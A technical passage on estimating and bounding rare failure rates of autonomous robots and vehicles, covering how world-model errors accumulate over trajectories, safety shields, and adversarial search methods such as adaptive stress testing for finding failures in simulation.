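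Because such guarantees can be far too cautious, an alternative is cross-validation, in which engineers try several radii and keep the one that works best on data they held back. This works poorly for rare failures, because the held-back data may contain none. Protection then looks like a waste of money, and the best radius appears to be zero.

A better formula could shrink the radius, but there is a limit. A failure rate just under 3/N produces N trips without a failure more than 5 percent of the time, so a confidence set that always excluded such rates after a clean record would miss the true rate that often. Without outside assumptions, the worst-case bound therefore can't reliably improve on the rule of three.

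Experts can supply such assumptions. In *Distributions or Quantiles?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) study ambiguity sets that combine a distance from the model with limits set by experts or regulators. One such limit is a range for the average of the worst outcomes. Its lower end excludes tails that are too mild, and its upper end excludes tails that nobody finds credible. They also study KL balls in which every distribution must have the same mean as the model.

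Fixing the mean does little to limit the rare failures an adversary can add, even though ordinary data can establish a mean quite well. In the bell curve example, the adversary raised the mean by only 0.0001 and could cancel that by shifting all the other draws very slightly the other way. A cap on the tail does limit the adversary, but the bound is then largely the expert's opinion about the tail, where experts have the least experience. The cap will not allow for failures the expert has never thought of, such as open hatches.

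The company could also measure how far its simulators have been from reality in the past. Blanchet and Murthy similarly set the radius in the rainfall example by estimating the divergence between the recorded maxima and the fitted curve. They tested their method on 2,000 draws from a power law with a sudden jump, in which every value above 5 was 50 higher. The standard method's estimates of the value exceeded once in 1,000 draws were mostly far too low, while the robust bound stayed above the true value. However, about 17 percent of the draws lay beyond the jump, so the misfit could be detected from the data.

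A hatch open on 1 trip in 100,000 leaves no such trace. Even if a model is perfect, a finite sample differs from it by chance. For a standard bell curve and a million draws, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between sample and model averages about 0.0013. That is 13 times the radius in the worked example and 130 times the distance the model moves when the hatches are opened. Reducing the average chance difference to 10⁻⁴ would take about 170 million draws. At that radius the worst-case failure probability is 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the company could establish the same bound with about 31,000 real trials and no failures. Counting failures therefore takes thousands of times less data for a single failure set, although the ball also covers every other set.

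The company would learn more from a list of real failures that earlier simulators had missed than from an average distance, but such lists are short. If two unforeseen failures occurred in ten million trips, the 95 percent upper bound on their rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per trip. The bound applies to next year's trips only if the streets and the robot stay much the same.

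## How small errors per step add up over a trajectory

A world model uses the robot's current state and action to predict its state a tenth of a second later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Whether the robot fails depends on the whole trip, or trajectory, and a 100-second trip takes 1,000 steps. To bound the failure probability, the company has to know how far 1,000 small errors can move the distribution over trajectories.

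### From one step to a whole trip

Write h for everything that has happened on a trip up to some step, and s for what happens next. The longer course has probability P(h)P(s|h) in the world and Q(h)Q(s|h) in the model. The difference splits into two parts:

P(h)P(s|h) − Q(h)Q(s|h) = P(h)[P(s|h) − Q(s|h)] + Q(s|h)[P(h) − Q(h)].

Now take absolute values, add them up over all h and s, and halve the result. The first part becomes the total variation between the real and the predicted next step, averaged over real trips. Call this the one-step gap. In the second part Q(s|h) adds up to 1 over all s, which leaves the total variation that had already built up by the previous step. Each step therefore adds at most its own gap. If both distributions start from the same place, then after H steps

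TV(P, Q) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H,

where ε_t is the gap at step t. The robot's control software adds nothing, because it is the same in the world and in the model.

KL divergence adds up exactly. The probability of a trip is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of P/Q for the trip is the sum of the logarithms for the steps. Averaging over real trips gives the chain rule,

KL(P‖Q) = κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_H,

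where κ_t is the average KL divergence of step t.

The two sums can give very different bounds. Suppose the one-step gap is 10⁻⁴ because the model leaves out an accident that happens on 1 step in 10,000. Over 1,000 steps the robot has a 9.5 percent chance of meeting it, close to the 0.1 that the first sum allows, and the KL divergence is infinite. Now suppose the gap is 10⁻⁴ because the model's bell curve for sideways gusts is shifted by 0.00025 standard deviations. The KL divergence is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per step and 3 × 10⁻⁵ per trip. If the simulator's failure rate is 10⁻⁶, the exact KL bound limits the true rate to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, while the total variation sum still allows 0.1. Small errors in everyday noise are much less dangerous than omissions of the same size, so the company has to know which kind of error its model makes.

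### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, this kind of result is called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Applied to failure probabilities, the lemma implies that if the one-step gap is at most ε in every state, the model's estimate of the probability of failure within H steps is off by at most Hε.

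The usual bound is for a sum of rewards and has a factor of about H². By step t the two distributions differ by at most tε, so if each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step t is wrong by at most tε. Adding up all the steps gives ε(1 + 2 + … + H), or εH(H + 1)/2. Papers often replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error grows with its square. A trip can fail only once, so the bound on its failure probability has only a factor of H, while the H² factor applies to harm that builds up at every step, such as time spent blocking a cycle lane.

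Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard proof overcounts error, because it adds a new share ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after all of the probability has been misplaced. With a discount factor γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, the original lemma allows an error nearly ten times the largest possible total reward. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the probability that the model's distribution and the true one still share. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap remains after each step, so the total variation after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

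For safety work the improvement is slight, because the two bounds differ noticeably only when both are far too large to be useful. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.095. More importantly, Lobel and Parr prove that the one-step gap alone can't give a tighter bound. Their proof uses a system with two states. In one version, the system stays in the good state forever. In the other, it drops into the bad state with probability ε at each step and never leaves. If the bad state is a failure, the probability of failure within H steps in this second version is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model, not from a cleverer analysis of the gap.

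### What one failure in a million requires

To certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 steps this way, the company needs one-step gaps near 10⁻⁹. The missing hatches alone create a larger gap of 10⁻⁸, because the robot meets one on 1 trip in 100,000, or 1 step in 100 million.

Splitting the trip into steps doesn't save any data either. By the rule of three, the company has to see three billion steps without an event missing from the model to confirm that such events occur on fewer than one step in a billion. That is three million trips, as many as it would need to bound the failure rate by counting failures.

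A model that predicts camera images has a much larger gap than that. If the average gap is ε, a program can correctly tell real next frames from generated ones at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time. So if a program is right 60 percent of the time, the gap is at least 0.2, and the sum reaches 1 within five steps. Most of that gap may come from details that don't affect safety, such as the texture of the paving. The company could compare only positions and speeds, but it would then have to show that nothing it left out affects what happens later.

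### Why the average error on training data misleads

Companies usually report a model's average one-step error on data like its training data. The sum above uses the average over trips driven by the software under test, which may encounter different situations. Suppose the recordings come from a cautious version that drove along the kerb on 1 step in 10,000, and the new version does so on 1 step in 10. If the error is 0.01 along the kerb and zero everywhere else, the average error is 10⁻⁶ on the recordings and 10⁻³ for the new version. Over 1,000 steps, the bound rises from 0.001 to 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second simulation lemma for this case, with an extra term for the difference between the tested software and the software that collected the data.

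Planning or training inside the model makes this accumulation of errors worse. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. When this happens, the software encounters the model's errors more often than it would by chance.

Even with the right software, the average gap can be small while the gap is large in the states where failures begin. At the edge of an open hatch, the real robot falls and the simulated one rolls on, so the gap is 1, but such steps are so rare that they add only 10⁻⁸ to the average.

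In *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) train a network to give every state a score between 0 and 1. The score must be 1 in the unsafe region and at most η at the start, and it must not rise on average from one step to the next. Within the model, the chance of ever reaching the unsafe region is then at most η, however long the trajectory. But a one-step gap of ε between the model and the real world can raise the average score by ε at every step, so the real-world bound grows with the number of steps H, to η + Hε.

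Their theorem removes the extra term only in the limit of infinite data covering the whole state space. As a practical correction for finite data, they suggest measuring the largest distance between real and simulated states in a sample of runs, enlarging the unsafe region by that distance and retraining the score. On four simulated tasks, including landing a rocket and flying a drone, this gave average lower bounds on safety of 87 to 98 percent, and the systems stayed safe in 99.9 to 100 percent of test runs. However, the distance can be much larger in a state that the sample missed.

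### Shields that look ahead in a learned model

A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot takes it and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Many shields use a learned model to look ahead, so their guarantees depend on how the model's errors add up.

An early example is SPICE, which Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, built for robots that are still learning. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on the present that guarantees a given result later. In their example, a car moves at speed 0.9 under a limit of 1. An acceleration of a changes its speed by 0.1a per step, and the model may be wrong by up to 0.01 per step. Working backwards from the limit, the shield finds that the next two accelerations must satisfy

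0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the car can't brake and its software proposes an acceleration of 1, the shield reduces it to 0.8. The allowance for error is 0.01 after one step and 0.02 after two. After ten steps it would be 0.1, leaving no room below the limit for any net acceleration.

Anderson and colleagues prove that a state i steps ahead, within the shield's horizon, is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^i, where δ is the chance that the model's prediction of the next state is off by more than the allowed error. This has the same form as Lobel and Parr's overlap. The proof assumes that δ holds in every state and that a linear approximation to the model stays within its error limits over the horizon. On ten simulated tasks, SPICE had on average 89 percent fewer safety violations during training than a standard method without a model, and 73 percent fewer than a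 shield based on a learned danger score. It had 1,169 violations on a car-racing task, and it did worse than the danger-score shield on three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the linear approximation and the short horizon caused these failures, since a danger that develops slowly lies beyond the few steps the shield examines.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a fuller guarantee. The system learns two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One does the task, and the backup policy only tries to stay safe. Before each action, the shield calculates the probability of a violation within the next H* steps if the robot takes the proposed action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability exceeds the budget for that step, the backup policy takes over.

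When the shield has to learn its model by counting transitions, Goodall and Belardinelli require a one-step gap of at most ε′/H* for every combination of state and action. By the sum of one-step gaps, the calculated risk is then wrong by at most ε′, and the shield subtracts this margin from the budget. If the budgets of all steps add up to at most ε and the backup policy starts with a risk below ε, their theorem limits the probability of a violation to ε. (The proof appears to leave out violations that the backup policy causes before the shield first approves an action. Counting those gives 2ε.)

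The guarantee also assumes that every excessive risk shows up within H* steps, and that the robot has tried every action in every state often enough. The number of tries needed for each action in each state grows as the number of states times (H*/ε′)². For 100 states, a horizon H* of 30 and a margin ε′ of 0.01, that is about 900 million tries, before constant and logarithmic factors. Some of those states are next to a failure, where a real robot can't practise safely.

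For a rate of one in a million, the requirement is even stricter than the plain sum implies. Spreading a total risk of 10⁻⁶ evenly over 1,000 steps leaves 10⁻⁹ per step, and with a horizon of 30, one-step gaps must then be near 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Goodall and Belardinelli call the even split overly conservative and prefer to assign each step only its immediate risk.

The version with a model estimated from counts was tested on nine small tasks, such as grid worlds and a simple Pacman, with required safety probabilities of 0.95 to 0.99. It fell short on four, though one shortfall was within the margin of error. In the worst case, 3.3 percent of episodes broke the rule when 1 percent was allowed. On Pacman, a shield using the true transition probabilities achieved a safety probability of 0.997 and nearly the full reward. Errors in the learned model reduced the safety probability to 0.984 and the reward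 to about 6 percent of the maximum.

For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the counts with a neural world model and run 512 imagined futures before each action. Compared with the same agent without a shield, the shielded agent had a violation rate 9 to 23 times lower on three robot navigation tasks. On a submarine game, the shield cut the rate by 86 percent for one rule but only 16 percent for another. The theorem doesn't cover these results. The shield allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step of games lasting up to 27,000 steps, so the allowed risks could add up to 270.

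### Correcting the model while the robot moves

A robot can also check its model's predictions against what its cameras show a moment later. *When World Models Lie* uses this check to correct the safety judgement during operation. The robot's world model compresses each camera view into a list of numbers, the latent state. A second network gives each latent state a safety value, which is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does.

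At each step, the program measures the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one it infers from the new image. It keeps a list of these errors and sets a radius that most of them fall within. If errors exceed the radius on more than a target share of steps, such as 20 percent, the program increases the radius; otherwise it shrinks it. The program then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value. If this value is below a threshold, a safety policy takes over. The robot can therefore work almost normally while its predictions are accurate, but becomes more cautious as they get worse.

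In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as anything in its training data. With two rival methods, the car failed to react and crashed. One measures how much predictions differ across several copies of the model, but all the copies made the same mistake, so their predictions matched. The new method detected the jump in prediction error and steered the car away in time.

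The researchers also tested the new method on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts under each of three conditions with four methods, 480 runs in total. With ordinary throws, every method rescued many of the failed attempts. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the best competing method rescued half as many as the new method. This comparison rests on only 20 failed attempts per condition, but the difference is large. The correction took about 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available.

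The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it does not limit how often the robot fails. With the settings for a simulated arm, the error may exceed the radius on a fraction of steps as high as 0.3 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps, and this bound holds for only 95 percent of trajectories. The error could exceed the radius on all the steps just before a failure. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble those used for calibration, which may stop being true once the safety policy starts to intervene. The paper calls the method reactive and claims no formal guarantee of safety.

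The correction is reactive, so it can't fix an error that appears only once the failure has begun. Suppose the delivery robot needs eight steps to stop, and its model mistakes an open hatch for dark pavement. The predicted and inferred states agree until the front wheel drops. The error then jumps, the radius grows and the safety policy brakes, but it is too late. The correction helps only if the model starts to go visibly wrong at least eight steps before the edge, as it did on the slippery road.

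### When errors shrink

Total variation treats a prediction that is wrong by a millimetre like one that is wrong by a kilometre. For a machine that moves almost predictably, it is more useful to follow the distance between the real and predicted states. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the real motion multiplies any existing difference by at most L per step. If e is the present error, the next one is at most ε + Le. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to show that the error after k steps is at most

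ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With ε = 1 millimetre and L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 centimetre. After 1,000 steps, it can reach 1 metre with L = 1 and about 2 kilometres with L = 1.01. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves the same three patterns for errors in predicted latent states, where L describes the learned model instead of the real motion. A robot that steers back towards the middle of the pavement has an L below 1 for its sideways position, so old errors fade as new ones arrive.

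Experiments show that errors can grow or shrink over a trajectory. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four types of world model on simple simulated physics. One type, which predicts each state only from the one before, was the most accurate on several tasks, but its errors grew exponentially over longer runs. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and any model can predict an object that doesn't move.

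Recovery has a similar effect on probabilities. The sum of one-step gaps treats every error as if it led to a failure. An exact version weights each possible next state by the model's probability of failing later from there. Each step then contributes at most its gap times the spread of these probabilities among the possible next states. If the robot can nearly always recover, and the spread is at most 0.001, then 1,000 steps with a gap of 10⁻⁴ add at most 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability instead of 0.1. If the model overestimates the chance of recovery, that error appears as a gap at a later step, closer to the failure, where the spread approaches 1.

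Stabilising dynamics also stop helping at sudden changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists contact between objects and abrupt changes in motion among the main reasons long predictions break down, and finds that no current remedy eliminates the problem. At the edge of a hatch, a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the robot rolls past or falls in, and no moderate value of L describes that step. A model could therefore predict the robot's position to within a centimetre for the whole trip and still be wrong about whether it arrives.

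## Searching for the worst scenario

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly, so engineers often use an optimisation program to search for them. The program chooses the pedestrians' movements, the wind and the errors in the robot's sensors, runs the trip, and uses the outcome to choose harder conditions. A few thousand runs can find a collision that random simulation produces once in several million runs. But these failures occur in the model, and the program is also very good at finding places where the model is wrong.

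*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews such programs for black-box systems, which engineers test only by supplying inputs and observing what happens, usually because the systems are too complex to analyse from the inside.

### Three optimisation problems

Let x stand for the disturbances, meaning everything on a trip that the robot doesn't control. With the robot and its starting point given, x determines the whole scenario. A safety margin g(x) says how far the trip stayed from failure. It is positive for safe trips and zero or negative for failures. There are three different things to search for:

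- any failure: find an x with g(x) ≤ 0;
- the most severe failure: minimise g(x);
- the most likely failure: maximise Q(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

The first problem is called falsification because a single failure refutes the claim that the robot is always safe. Programs often solve it by minimising g and stopping at the first failure, so people easily confuse it with the second problem.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the delivery robot. Usually the pedestrian is 4.5 metres ahead and the robot needs 2 metres to stop. Let u and w be two independent disturbances, each following a standard bell curve. Each unit of u brings the pedestrian 0.4 metres closer, and each unit of w makes the pavement slippery enough to add 0.3 metres to the stopping distance. The margin is then

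g(u, w) = 2.5 − 0.4u − 0.3w.

A falsification program might return u = 7 and w = 0, where the pedestrian appears 1.7 metres ahead on a normal pavement. If the program may raise each disturbance to 8, the most severe failure is u = w = 8, where the robot needs 4.4 metres to stop and has 1.3. The most likely failure is u = 4 and w = 3, where it needs exactly the 2.9 metres it has. The model's probability density there is about 160,000 times as high as at the first failure and 2 × 10²² times as high as at the most severe one. An engineer who mistook the most severe failure for a realistic one would redesign the robot for a trip that is extremely unlikely under the model.

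The margin must also be defined carefully, because it is the only feedback the program gets. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The standard margin at any moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100, where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet, and the margin of the flight is the smallest value over time. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the margin at that moment is 2,500. Bringing them closer in height doesn't change it, so the program gets no guidance on height until they are close horizontally. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the margin like this. Rescaling the variables helps but requires knowing their ranges in advance.

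For the most likely failure, the same survey gives an objective that may be easier to optimise: minimise g(x) − λQ(x), where the user chooses the weight λ. If λ is poorly chosen, the minimum is no longer the most likely failure. In the braking example, any λ above about 16 gives the safe, undisturbed trip a better score than the most likely collision.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure over a whole trajectory. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the surroundings as an adversary that chooses a disturbance x_t at every step t, after the system has responded to the previous one. The adversary tries to maximise

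Q(x₁|s₁) × Q(x₂|s₂) × … × Q(x_T|s_T), subject to the trajectory ending in A,

where s_t is the state of the simulation at step t. Reinforcement learning needs rewards instead of a constraint, so the adversary receives

- log Q(x_t|s_t) at each step, which adds up to the logarithm of the product above;
- a fixed reward if the trajectory ends in failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it ends safely.

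The gap between the last two must be large enough that any failure scores better than any safe trajectory. In the braking example, suppose a collision adds 0 to the score and a miss subtracts 10,000 plus 1,000 per metre. Leaving out the constant in the log-density, the undisturbed trip then scores −12,500. A trip with u = w = 3 misses by 0.4 metres and scores −10,409, so the program can use the miss distance to search for a collision. Collisions differ in score only by their likelihood. The one at u = 7 scores −24.5, and the most likely one scores −12.5.

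Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had it only as a compiled program, so their search couldn't read or set its internal state. The search instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying them.

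The solver was Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree whose branches are sequences of seeds. At each branching point it follows the branch with the highest value of

average total reward + c √(log N / n),

where N counts the visits to the branching point, n the visits to that branch, and c sets how much the program explores. When it leaves the explored part of the tree, it adds a step and completes the encounter with random seeds. It then updates the averages along the path. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the program adds new ones at a branching point only gradually, as visits accumulate.

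The researchers counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within the 500 and 100 feet mentioned above. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 for each. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In some failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react. In others, all three aircraft received conflicting messages because ACAS X coordinated them in pairs. It then told all of them to hold the same climb rate while they converged. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

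The 18 percent is the search's success rate and is almost useless for estimating how often ACAS X fails. In about six million randomly simulated encounters from the same traffic model, a later prototype had a near-collision in 1.7 out of every 10,000.

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the adversary for making only one of them fail. They searched 2,700 encounters, kept the ten best paths from each, and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Paths from the same encounter tend to be similar, so it is fairer to count encounters: 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. This result agrees with random simulations that found ACAS X safer, and the search also gave the developers specific cases in which ACAS X did worse.

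### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. The paper compared tree search over seeds with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the current positions and speeds and outputs a bell curve from which the program draws the next disturbance. Training shifts the curve towards disturbances that earned more reward. The network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, whereas the tree search learns each branch separately.

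The study reports that the network needed 0.8 to 1 million simulator steps in each of three scenarios, while tree search needed 491 million, 1.85 million and 1.61 billion. The researchers had multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to allow for repeated runs. A single run took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find its first collision. On a single run, tree search therefore needed about 6 and 16 times as many steps as the network in the first and third scenarios, but far fewer in the second.

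The network's collisions also scored as more likely, but the score was only a proxy for likelihood. At each step, the adversary's penalty was log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the log-density falls by M²/2. One nearly impossible disturbance could therefore score as more likely than ten ordinary ones. A single disturbance of ten standard deviations received a penalty of 2.4 instead of 50, while ten disturbances of one standard deviation received a total penalty of 6.9 instead of 5.

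### Unavoidable and near-identical failures

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision in two of the three crosswalk scenarios. The third revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped off the kerb. A search that counts every collision as a success will often return collisions that no driver could have avoided. It also tends to return the same collision repeatedly, a drawback that *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) attributes to falsification methods in general.

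In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried a remedy for each problem. To avoid finding collisions in which the car was blameless, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how a car must brake or steer once a situation becomes dangerous. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the time. The car was blameless in the most common type of collision found with the ordinary reward, but it had broken the rules in every collision found with the new one, and in most of them for over a quarter of the time.

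To get more variety, they rewarded each new failure for its average distance from the failures already found. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the ordinary reward produced 25 failures, all with a pedestrian walking up to a stopped car. With the reward for variety, 15 of the 25 were still of this type. An engineer can use only the other 10, in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian (4 failures) or the second car came too close to the first (6 failures).

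The responsibility rules help designers, but they change the failure set A. If the city cares how many people the robot hits, a collision the robot could not have avoided still counts towards P(A).

### What other optimisers need

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists surrogate models, genetic algorithms and the cross-entropy method among the other optimisers used for falsification. The best choice depends mostly on what the simulator provides and how long a run takes.

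| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | A margin and a small number of disturbance variables | Hard to use with many variables |
| Cross-entropy method | A margin, an adjustable distribution and thousands of runs | May settle on one kind of failure |
| Tree search | A simulator that can replay a run from its seeds | Learns little about one branch from another |
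| Deep reinforcement learning | Usually the simulator's state, and very many runs | May settle on one kind of failure |
| Gradient search | A differentiable simulator and score | Finds failures only near its starting point |
| Multi-fidelity search | A cheap simulator that resembles the costly one | The cheap simulator can mislead it |

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that take hours per run. It fits a fast statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the outcome of each untried disturbance and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then runs the simulator on a disturbance where failure looks likely or the prediction is uncertain. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses such a surrogate mainly to estimate the failure probability, but also finds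 individual failures and the most likely one.

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the worst of them, moves the distribution towards those and repeats. Suppose each batch in the braking example has 1,000 trips, and the centre of the bell curve moves to the average of the worst 100 while its width stays the same. The centre starts 5 units from the most likely collision and moves about 1.75 units towards it each time, so the third batch contains about 70 collisions. Plain sampling would need 3.5 million trips on average to find one.

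Gradient search needs the most from the simulator, because every calculation from disturbance to margin must be differentiable. But a single run shows how to adjust every disturbance, which matters when there are a million of them. Learned simulators are usually differentiable because they are neural networks, while older traffic simulators often aren't.

Multi-fidelity search looks for failures mostly in a crude simulator that takes little compute, and uses a more accurate simulator to check and correct it. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, tested this on a four-by-four grid where an adversary tried to block or hit a moving target. The accurate simulator had puddles in which a move succeeded only 20 percent of the time, while the crude one left out their effect. Information passed between the two simulators in both directions. Early on, the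 method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search that used only the accurate simulator, but the advantage disappeared as both searches converged. The gain should matter most when accurate runs are scarce, though results from a grid this small are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a city.

### Steering a video world model

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, June 2026) applies gradient search to video diffusion models. Once the past images and the robot's planned actions are fixed, the video depends only on the starting noise, so the method searches for noise that produces a specified event.

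The user describes the event in words, such as a collision or spilled coffee beans. A second model, which can interpret video, assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" for whether the event occurs, and the score is log p(yes) − log p(no). The program then changes the noise in the direction that raises the score. For the driving model, tracing the effect of the noise exactly through all 50 generation steps would take too much memory, so the program uses the gradient at the finished video as an approximation.

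If the search pushes the noise too far, the model produces nonsense. The driving model starts from 921,600 random numbers, and the length of such a list (the square root of the sum of the squares) is almost always within 3 of 960. A list of zeros has the highest probability density, but random sampling would never produce it, so high density alone doesn't make noise realistic. Seo and colleagues therefore add penalties that keep the length near 960 and prevent patterns that random noise would not have.

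They tested the method on 100 failed attempts by a robot arm at six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. Given the first images and the arm's actions, the world model predicted a failure in 54 percent of cases without steering and 94 percent with it. Steering also produced failures for some real attempts that had succeeded. The researchers argue that many of these were risky and had succeeded by luck, which is plausible but hard to confirm from one attempt each. The robot's success rate rose from 39 to 71 percent when they gave less weight in training to demonstrations that failed under steering, and stayed at 39 percent when all demonstrations counted equally.

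For rare driving events, such as a collision or a pedestrian crossing, 20 steps of steering matched the description better than the best of 40 random videos. Generating the random videos took at least as much computing time, since each one takes one to two minutes and 20 steps of steering take about half an hour. The comparison covers only five scenes, and another AI model scored the match.

Steering still searches only near its starting point. Two random lists of noise for the driving model are about 1,360 apart, and the program moves much less than that, so it can miss a failure it would have found from a different starting point.

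### What a search result proves

If the search finds a failure, then failure is possible in the model. If the failure scenario has a definite probability under the simulator, that probability is a lower bound on Q(A), though often an extremely small one.

A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the probability of failure. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near-collision, and Lee and colleagues state that they can't tell whether none was reachable or the program missed it. If the 2,000 simulations of one encounter had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have limited its failure probability to 0.15 percent. The rule doesn't apply here because the program chose the runs, so they don't reflect how often events happen under Q. A company therefore needs both a search, to find failures it can study, and random runs, to get this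 bound.

Knowing how fast the margin can change makes it possible to put an upper bound on Q(A). In the braking example, the margin changes by at most 0.5 metres when the pair (u, w) moves by one unit. A single undisturbed run with a margin of 2.5 metres therefore rules out every failure within 5 units. Under the model, disturbances further out than that have a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, so Q(A) is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The exact value of Q(A) is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

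This works because there are only two variables. The crosswalk simulation has six variables per pedestrian at each of up to 100 steps. With 600 independent variables of this kind, nearly every trip lies about 24 units from the undisturbed one, so ruling out failures within 5 units puts almost no limit on the failure rate.

### What the most likely failure says about the rest

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) write in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures", since no other failure is more likely. Its probability is an upper bound for each individual failure, but not for all failures combined. For example, a million different failures with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each add up to a probability of 10⁻³.

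Totals like this arise easily when failures are trajectories. Suppose a trip has 100 steps, a strong gust hits the robot at each step with a probability of 1 percent, and the robot tips over if it meets at least four gusts. One of the most likely failures has gusts at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 and nowhere else. Its probability is 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁹⁶, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁹. But there are nearly four million ways to place four gusts, and the total probability of failure is 1.8 percent. A company that used the probability of that single trajectory as its failure rate would underestimate the rate by a factor of almost five million.

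With continuous disturbances, the search returns a probability density rather than a probability. Lee and colleagues describe near-collisions with densities between 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which they use only as a relative measure. A density's value depends on the units, such as whether altitude is in feet or metres. The most likely failure can also be as unrepresentative as the list of zeros in StressDream. In the crosswalk example, the most likely failure has almost no sensor noise, although real sensors always have some.

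A correct version of the bound uses the total probability of all scenarios that are at most as likely as the failure the search found. If no failure is more likely than that one, every failure belongs to this set, so Q(A) can't exceed the set's probability. For the gusts, the set consists of all trips with at least four gusts, and the bound is exactly 1.8 percent. With hundreds of continuous variables, the set usually contains nearly everything, and the bound is close to 1. The bound also requires proof that the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and his co-authors acknowledge that adaptive stress testing can get stuck at a local maximum.

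### When the optimiser exploits the model's errors

So far, the model has been right. Now suppose that the real robot stops with 2 metres to spare on each of a million different trips, while the simulator's margin has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A randomly chosen trip has a 1 in 32,000 chance of ending in a false collision in the simulator, so about 32 of the million do. A better optimiser searching for the smallest margin finds the simulator's worst errors more reliably, and a perfect one returns one of these false collisions every time.

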